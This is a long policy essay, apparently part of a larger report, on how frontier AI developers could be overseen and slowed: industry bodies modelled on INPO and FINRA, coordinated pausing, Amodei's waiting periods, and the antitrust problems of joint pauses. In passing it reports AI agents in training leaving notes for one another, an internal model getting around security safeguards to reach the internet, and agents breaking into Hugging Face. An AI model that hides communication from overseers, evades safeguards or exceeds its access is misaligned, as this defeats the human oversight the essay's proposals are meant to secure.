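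Since the 1980s, American plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and there has been no accident like Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because government oversight continued throughout and every American nuclear power company belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

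### Why AI is harder than nuclear power

Nuclear companies gain financially from much of what INPO asks of them. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a safer plant is often more profitable. By contrast, an AI developer that spends another month testing a model usually earns less.

INPO's founders also competed less than AI developers do because, as King and Lenox point out, government regulation limited competition between them. An engineer from one power company can inspect another's reactor without learning much that would help win its customers. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training runs might come back with ideas worth billions of dollars. An AI body would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, with strict limits on when they could go to work for a developer.

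INPO's secrecy would also be a problem for an AI body. Members speak frankly partly because INPO never publishes their grades, and the public can accept this because the NRC also inspects the plants. The United States has no equivalent agency for AI, so if a new body kept its grades private, the public would have no government inspections to rely on instead.

The arrangement is also under strain in nuclear power. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the nine have never built a reactor, and one said it was too early to commit. Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. A self-regulating body can thus become a reason to weaken the public regulator that makes it effective. A law creating such a body for AI should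 set a minimum number of government inspections, however good the body's record is.

### FINRA's legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress allowed brokers to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Almost every firm that wants to sell investments to the public must join, so it cannot escape the rules by resigning, as a chemical company could.

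FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, roughly 4% of the company's revenue that year. Members' fees pay for most of its work, but people from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board. The SEC approves nearly all of its rules, can inspect it, and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An American AI body would probably face the same limit, so it could not make the final decision on whether a developer may operate.

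These powers have not prevented serious failures. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from a company whose brokerage FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined. The fraud was in the company's investment advice business, which FINRA had no authority to examine. Even so, FINRA's 2009 review found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. An AI body with authority only over released models would similarly be unable to examine internal prototypes.

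FINRA has thousands of members and could keep operating without almost any one of them. An AI body would depend much more on each member. If five developers equally shared the cost of a body the size of INPO, each would pay about $22 million a year. They could easily afford it, but if one withheld its fee, the body would lose a fifth of its income. The law should make the fee compulsory and let the government collect it.

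### Agencies and licensed verifiers

A government agency doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies it regulates, but it needs people who understand the technology. The oil spill commission thought regulators would probably never match the industry's expertise, partly because they can't match its salaries. An agency in that position may end up relying on the companies it supervises. In 2004, for example, the SEC began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

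Direct government inspection may suit frontier AI better than oil or banking, because there are so few developers. A few dozen well-paid specialists could plausibly inspect all of them, and Congress could exempt those posts from ordinary pay limits. But a government can change an agency's priorities or cut its budget soon after an election. A separate body funded by industry would have some protection from that.

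Licensed private verifiers could supply some of the expertise, but one of the other bodies would still have to license them and check their work. As Responsible Care showed, adding a verifier may change very little if the standard doesn't require much.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can and can't do

AI developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum covers most of the leading American developers, but in 2025 it did not include xAI or any Chinese company.

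In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, attempts by outsiders to attack or misuse them, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This is useful because if one developer finds a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards, the others can check whether it works on theirs. But sharing is voluntary, and developers have the least reason to share the information that would most embarrass them. In May 2026, OpenAI noticed that agents in training were leaving notes for one another, and every other developer would have benefited from knowing this.

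The Forum has also published technical reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports describe good practice and give developers a common vocabulary, which is a sensible start on a standard, but they do not set a limit that every member must observe. They may still acquire some legal weight, because California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Legislators should be careful here, since the Interior Department's reliance on the American Petroleum Institute began with documents of the same kind.

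The Forum has part of two of RAND's four elements: some expertise and the beginnings of a set of requirements. It has no power to inspect members' logs, so if one member shortened a test, the others would probably not find out. Even if they did, the Forum could not fine the company or delay its model. It could ask the company to leave, but both sides would then lose the information they had been sharing, and the company could keep releasing models. Suspension from INPO is a more serious threat because the insurer and the NRC would both respond to it.

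The Forum would become more like INPO if its members paid for permanent inspectors and agreed to report serious findings to the government. They could start without waiting for Congress, subject to competition law. But members would still control the budget and choose the board, so the Forum should not have the final say on whether a member has complied. It is better suited to technical work that developers have good reasons to share, such as designing tests and warning one another about attacks.

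### Developers' proposals for a new body

Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government resembles FINRA in form. Whether it worked like FINRA would depend on details the industry might resist, including compulsory membership, a board with a majority of outsiders, and authority over models that developers use only internally. Without these, it could end up more like Responsible Care.

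OpenAI made a broader proposal on 21 September, eight days before the White House Accord. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reported that the company wanted the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI, including standards for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for a mechanism to align national and international standards, and for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. The company would build on existing organisations such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body.

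Common measurements would help whichever body runs the standard, because two developers can currently test for the same danger in different ways and publish scores that nobody can compare. Measurements and incident reports help with verification, but neither would make a developer change its behaviour. The Center tests models under voluntary agreements, so it would need new legal powers to enforce anything.

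*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards. Nuclear power offers some encouragement. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, one of four regional centres of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organises international peer reviews. Two Chinese state-owned power companies belong to that centre and accept its reviews, even though the American and Chinese governments are rivals. No government heads the association, however, which may make it easier for Chinese companies to join than a body led by Washington. INPO also reports that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share abroad, and an AI body would probably face tighter restrictions from the start.

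## Agreeing joint pauses and limits on pace

INPO tells nuclear power companies how carefully to run a reactor but not how much electricity to sell, whereas some proposals for AI would restrict output. In a coordinated pause, rivals would stop certain work at the same time, and under a limit on pace they would all do it more slowly. Both resemble a cartel, since customers would wait longer for better models and no member could win business by releasing first. A pause might raise members' profits for a while, because they could keep selling their existing models and spend less on new ones. It therefore matters a great deal whether a definite danger triggers the pause and whether someone other than the members decides when to end it.

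### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out what Lawfare calls the most developed proposal for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
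3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Members would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They can do this when customers use a model over the internet, but not when anyone can download its weights, so Alaga and Schuett propose that members stop releasing open-weight frontier models.

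When one developer reports a failure, the others have to stop too, because models of similar size and design are likely to develop similar capabilities. Otherwise, a rival might carry on enlarging or selling a model with the same dangerous ability. Alaga and Schuett do not specify what score counts as a failure or how similar two models must be, though they mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible measures of similarity. One failure could stop the whole industry if comparable training compute is enough for models to count as similar, but if architecture and data must match as well, every rival could argue that its model was different.

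All four versions of the scheme have the same trigger and stop the same work, but they differ in who is in charge.

| Version | Who checks that work has stopped | Who decides when it resumes | How a developer could carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Keep the test result quiet, or resume early |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | Hide the work from rivals, or pay the contractual penalty |
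| Mutual auditor | One auditor that every member uses | The auditor | Show the auditor a different model from the one in training |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Hide the work and risk a fine |

The pausing agreement is the most like a cartel, because members watch one another and decide jointly when to start again. A developer whose current model sells well would have a reason to prolong the pause, and one with a new model ready would have a reason to end it, regardless of the danger. An auditor would have neither incentive because it has no model to sell. It can also pass on news of a failure without the developers talking to one another, which may reduce their legal risk under competition law. Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would benefit society and what developers might accept, though they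 think governments should eventually make pausing compulsory.

A leading developer might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. If several auditors used different tests, a developer that had fallen behind might want to fail one so that it could catch up during the pause. Alaga and Schuett would make the tests transparent and encourage whistleblowers, reasoning that several teams would have to cooperate to fake a failure. They would also tie contractual penalties to revenue, so that a developer could not treat them as a modest fee for continuing. Cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause, but this would not stop a developer that owns its chips.

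Nobody has tried the scheme, and Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence of its benefits. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing with that principle is easier than accepting a pause because a rival's model has failed. *Response to coordinated pausing* makes the related criticism that developers worried about falling behind would need a clearer account of what they stand to gain.

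### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In July 2026, employees of AI developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which called for something milder than a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to leaving the brakes connected and refusing to attach a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another commenter liked the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the pace.

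Amodei's September essay took up the same term. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, while training continues. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who can verify later promises about pace.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for the parts that are legally difficult.
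3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Only the first step was something a company could do alone. The second is the joint restriction, and the essay's outline of it did not give a number. In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei moved from an agreement among companies to legislation, with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as applying only to companies at or near the frontier:

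- **Risk assessment:** a developer assesses a model whenever it starts training it or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed third parties test models, and can block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every developer has to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** a developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
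- **Pacing the frontier:** capability thresholds block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security have not kept up.

The second principle is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October, under which only a federal judge could block a model. The fifth resembles coordinated pausing, except that each model passes or fails by itself, so one developer's failure would not stop the others.

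### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. According to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it can use it for safety and security research.

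The effect depends on how much better the new model is at research. During the wait, researchers still have the old model. If the old model multiplies their speed by *a* and the new one by *b*, a wait of *w* days postpones the next model by:

> delay = w × (1 − a / b)

This holds as long as researchers using the old model could not finish the research for the next one during the wait. Suppose the next model needs 360 days of research without AI help, and the old model doubles researchers' speed. The table shows how many days the next model would take.

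| Speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the unaided speed | 120 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| 30 times the unaided speed | 12 | 25 | 68 | 96 |

These figures are illustrative, and real research also has to wait for chips and training runs. But they show an advantage of the waiting period, which barely slows a developer whose models are improving moderately but slows it a lot if they start improving explosively. A fixed-length pause would impose the same delay in both cases.

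Anthropic's 14-day wait looks weak by this measure. In the top row, it adds five days. In the bottom row, which is closer to what Amodei fears, a new generation would still arrive every 25 days, and human researchers could hardly understand one before the next appeared. Amodei concedes that the wait is much shorter than he recommends, but argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

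A developer could also evade a waiting period without openly breaking it. It could describe capability research as safety research, which might be partly true. Alaga and Schuett point out that training a model on people's judgements of its answers, a common safety technique, also makes the model more capable. The 14 days begin when training ends, so a developer might use an unfinished version before then. Under a law that covered only "significantly" more capable models, it could release five small improvements instead of one large one.

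Power meters would not reveal any of this, so verifying the wait requires embedded evaluators who can read what staff and agents have asked the new model to do.

### What developers have endorsed and what they have done

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

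*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman suggested, on the day the essay appeared, that a coordinated plan might be coming soon. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) adds that neither of the other companies immediately responded to questions. Lehane did not announce a limit on any company's pace. The White House Accord followed two weeks later, but its reported terms concern controls and outside checks rather than pace.

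Anthropic has done the most on its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November until at least January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Parekh writes that Anthropic's separate pause on general releases will last until its tools for detecting misuse improve.

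Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but Amodei calls them experiments, and the company can end them when it likes. He said the training delay will continue past January "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", in a statement quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

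OpenAI has also slowed down after failures of its own. The training pause that followed the Hugging Face incident was still partly in force in late August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet. This delay may have continued the earlier pause or been a separate one.

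Altman has since asked for more than OpenAI has promised. He told the UN Security Council that developers should delay training unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

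Reece suggests that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it should be allowed to get. A limit on speed is easier to write into a rule than a limit on intelligence, because an inspector can count the days between two events. Limiting intelligence requires a common scale, and testers may struggle to measure a model much more capable than they are. OpenAI has begun to share each model's perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and Amodei has credited this as a yardstick. Perplexity could help a standards body compare models, but it doesn't directly measure whether people can control them.

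Google and xAI have signed the Accord, but Lotz's report on the November announcements describes no comparable delay or waiting period at either company. The four leading developers publicly agree that AI should advance more carefully, but none has committed to a pace that a rival or a court could enforce.

| Design | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | What ends it | What a defector could hide |
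|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legal wait | A significantly more capable model | Using it to improve the next | Legislators set the period | 60 to 90 days pass | Capability research under a safety label |
| Amodei's thresholds | Capability ahead of safety and security | Training or deployment | Presumably the licensed or government testers | Safety and security catch up | Ability that the tests fail to bring out |
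| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A newly trained model that advances the frontier | Using it for capability research | Anthropic | 14 days pass | The same relabelling, unless evaluators see the records |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's own judgement | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied, in January at the earliest | Smaller experiments |
| OpenAI's proposed limit | A model too far ahead of people | Further gains in capability | Not settled | More confidence in safety, or more capable people | Progress kept inside the company |

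### One failed test under two designs

Suppose an auditor tests developer A's new model on 1 March and gets a cyberattack score of 62, above the limit of 50. Developer B plans to release a model of similar size and design on 8 March. B's model scored 45 in January, but B has trained it further since then.

Under coordinated pausing with a mutual auditor, A stops training and isolates its model the same day. The auditor tells the other developers and rules that B's model is similar, so B cancels its release. A third developer, C, has been selling a similar model since the autumn and restricts access to it. Over the next six weeks, A and the auditor trace the problem to a set of training exercises, and A adds new safeguards. The auditor repeats the test with the safeguards on and a stricter limit of 40. The model scores 38, and on 12 April the auditor lets everyone resume. B has lost five weeks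 because A's model failed a test. If B's model would have brought in $10 billion a year, the delay cost B nearly $1 billion in revenue.

Under the law that Amodei proposes, the tester blocks A's model until A has fixed it. B goes ahead on 8 March if its own test result is still acceptable, and can win A's customers while A's model is blocked. B's only restriction is that it cannot use the new model to build its successor until the waiting period ends. If the extra training has raised the true score from 45 to 60 and nobody has repeated the test, the public is exposed to the danger that everyone should have recognised from A's test.

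The two designs also give A different incentives. If a failure stops only A, its managers have a strong reason to cut the test short or keep the score just below 50. If a failure stops everyone, they have less to lose by being honest, but B may dispute the ruling that its model is similar, and a struggling developer may be glad to fail because its rivals must stop too.

A standard could combine the two. The auditor would notify every developer of a failure, and each would have two weeks to repeat the test on any model above a set level of compute. Developers would pause only the models that failed or were not retested in time. In the example, B would lose at most two weeks if its model was safe. This would restrict output less than a full joint pause, and the meaning of "similar" would matter much less. It would not cover a danger that the test could not detect.

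### The case against slowing down

If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, people will die because of delays to those cures. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI adds that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A counterargument is that pacing leaves existing models in use and postpones only some of AI's benefits, whereas a catastrophe could destroy those benefits. This is convincing for a delay of weeks tied to a known fault, but less so as the delay gets longer and the danger more speculative.

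Sceptics have long asked what developers would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Current models do both, so researchers can study real failures, and he believes an additional year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the wait he proposes would gain much less time. Even a 90-day wait adds only 30 days per generation in the moderate case above, so gaining a year would take about 12 generations. His argument supports the wait less well than it supports the capability thresholds, which could hold a model back for as long as necessary.

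A pause could also make progress more sudden. Researchers might keep improving their methods on small models, and developers might keep buying chips. When the pause ended, they could combine the better methods and extra chips in one very large training run, and capabilities would jump. Alaga and Schuett respond that a pause must slow capability research, not just releases. Capability research is the hardest part of developers' work for inspectors to see.

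If developers pause several times and nothing terrible happens, the public may stop believing the warnings. A pause may also lead regulators to think they have dealt with the problem. Alaga and Schuett think this overreliance on pauses is unlikely because most specialists already want several kinds of safeguard. They are less reassuring about false alarms, saying only that current warnings may still be justified as preparation for later models.

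The most politically powerful objection is that China would catch up. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overstated, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models for fear of the Communist Party's reaction. The last reason is now much weaker. Amodei now puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, so Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept going. He argues that export controls can protect the lead while American companies take reasonable precautions. On those figures, American companies could probably keep their lead through short delays, but not through a year-long pause unless China agreed to it.

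Other critics think the developers are doing far too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and argues that by pursuing the lead, the company pushes rivals to race too. Amodei replies that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to that promise, because the company itself would judge whether it still believed this.

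Joint slowing could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If five developers each wait 90 days, their ranking hardly changes, and all five have longer to earn money from the models they already sell. Amodei presents it as an advantage that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice their commercial position, but customers and smaller competitors could see this as a reason for suspicion. A rule that applied only near the frontier would leave smaller developers free to catch up, at least until they reached it.

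## Keeping the agreement within competition law

If five developers agreed to wait 90 days before releasing their next models, customers who paid more as a result could sue all five under American antitrust law, and a judge might not accept safety as a defense. The risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do. They can usually tell a rival about a dangerous fault without breaking the law, but promising a rival to hold back a product may be a crime.

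### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so Anthropic took no risk under it when it decided on its own to postpone a training run.

Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the court does not ask why the companies made it. Price-fixing, dividing up customers and joint limits on output normally fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which works in three steps:

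1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could build alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a coordinated pause looks like a joint limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court instead applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless rivals agree on some rules, but the NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to argue for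 the rule of reason on the same ground, since each can build and sell a model without the others' consent.

Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. There is little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if developers sign a formal agreement to pause. It is easier to defend an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one developer's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The features that make a pause work, such as a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for refusing to pause, are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

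A court can fine a company $100 million or more for a criminal antitrust violation and imprison its executives for up to ten years, though prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only over conduct that is illegal per se. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal authorities decide not to.

Even a public offer to pause development could attract regulators' attention. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has sometimes treated an offer to stop competing as unlawful even when nobody accepted it. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors the terms on which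 the company would stop undercutting a rival. An offer to pause for safety would be much harder to condemn than an offer about prices, but a cautious lawyer would still want to review it before publication.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to skimp on their work and produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that judges applying the rule of reason should ask how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. The Court thought only Congress could make an exception for dangerous goods, because so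 many ordinary products, including cars and medicines, can cause serious harm that an exception would amount to repealing the Act.

Developers could try to distinguish their case by arguing that AI could cause catastrophic harm, largely to people who never bought anything from them. Felstead suggests that this might make a court more sympathetic to a monitored pause with a defined trigger. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the cases differ mainly in scale. Developers would do better to argue that an agreement helps competition, for instance because common test scores let customers compare models, though this argument supports a shared test much better than a shared delay.

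Courts have good reason to be wary of rivals who jointly control the pace of a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the agreement as cooperation against smog, and they settled without a trial. An AI pause would delay a dangerous product instead of a protective one. But a court would need evidence to tell the difference, and the companies would hold most of it.

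### The routes that already exist

The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Writing a common test through a standards organisation is probably the safest of the existing routes. Courts usually judge standard-setting under the rule of reason, particularly if anyone affected can take part and companies with a commercial interest do not control the outcome. A 2004 law also spares qualifying standards organisations from triple damages if they notify the government, but not the companies that take part. Those companies have even less protection if they then promise one another not to sell any model that fails, because the standard then limits output. Standards that shut out rivals raise a separate problem.

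The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss if the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers the Act's definition of a joint venture broad enough to cover well-drafted safety research, including tests of prototypes. The economic case for such ventures is good because research also benefits companies that did not pay for it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, adds that the ventures should not unnecessarily restrain competition in the resulting products. The NCRPA excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. It also works better for formal ventures than for urgent, informal contact, such as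 a researcher calling a counterpart at another developer on the day they find a dangerous fault.

A company unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, for example, the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to let energy companies share information about cyber threats. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, and neither stops customers or states from suing. A letter would suit an agreement developers can plan well ahead, such as a common set of tests, but not an urgent response to a failed test.

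The agencies' guidelines on collaboration among competitors helped with smaller questions until they were withdrawn in December 2024. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026. In the meantime, they advised businesses to consult the statutes and case law. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security specifically. ProMarket mentions plans for a centre through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats, as several other industries already do.

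A statute requiring developers to wait would remove most of the competition-law problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution. Developers can also lobby together for such a statute, since the courts protect petitions to the government even when the petitioners hope to restrain competition.

Encouragement from officials protects companies much less than an order does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that official approval without authority from Congress gave them no immunity. The same reasoning would apply if the signatories of the White House Accord used their regular meetings to agree release dates. The Defense Production Act provides a narrow exception, giving companies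 a legal defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has formally sponsored for national defence. The government used this exception in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The Schiff–Banks bill, clause by clause

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the House version, H.R. 9914, the same day. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* lists it as waiting in the House Judiciary Committee. The sponsors modeled the bill on a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats.

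The exemption applies only to "covered" security risks, of which there are six:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, copying, weaponising or developing AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disruption or loss of control of critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health;
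- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- unauthorised access to a model that creates such a risk, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Unlike California's law, the list sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face would plausibly count under the fourth item. The list does not include harmful manipulation, which the EU Code does.

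**Sharing information.** Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, including software, data and staff, if they do so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. They need not notify anyone. A company that receives the information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, the safety team could read a rival's report but should not forward it to the sales team.

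**Agreeing to delay.** Companies may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, solely to reduce a covered risk. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department does not have to approve the plan, and the companies do not have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay.

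The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to allow other purposes if they account for "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action. A pause that helps a developer sell its existing model could therefore qualify, provided that the extra sales were not a significant part of the reason for the pause. Judges would have to infer motives from emails and minutes, and executives at the same company may have had different motives.

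**Burden of proof.** A developer that claims the exemption must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. This deters abuse, but a developer cannot be certain it is protected until a court rules. A developer has the strongest claim if it wrote down its reasons before it acted.

**Confidential notices.** The Justice Department may use a notice only to seek an injunction and must withhold it from the public. This protects details of an unrepaired flaw, but it also means that customers could face a joint delay without the government telling them about it. The bill does not require the companies to publish even a summary. In March, Felstead had proposed a more open approach, amending the NCRPA to permit limits on output through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

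**Injunctions.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not block an injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that the agreement will probably increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies meant well. Customers can still sue over conduct that falls outside the exemption.

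**Price-fixing and market allocation.** Under the bill, the provision on sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The bill has no such clause for the provision on delays. The drafters may have feared that the ban would cancel the exemption, since a joint delay can raise prices by itself. But without the clause, developers could argue that they may, for example, agree that one of them will release only to hospitals and another only to banks while they study a risk. They would still have to pass the exclusive-purpose test. A clearer bill would apply the ban to both provisions and add that a delay within the terms of the notice does not, by itself, count as price-fixing.

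### The Latta amendment and the defence bill

The exemption first appeared as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Latta drafted this proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. It differs from the later bill in ways that would matter in court.

| | Latta amendment, June | S. 5105, July |
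|---|---|---|
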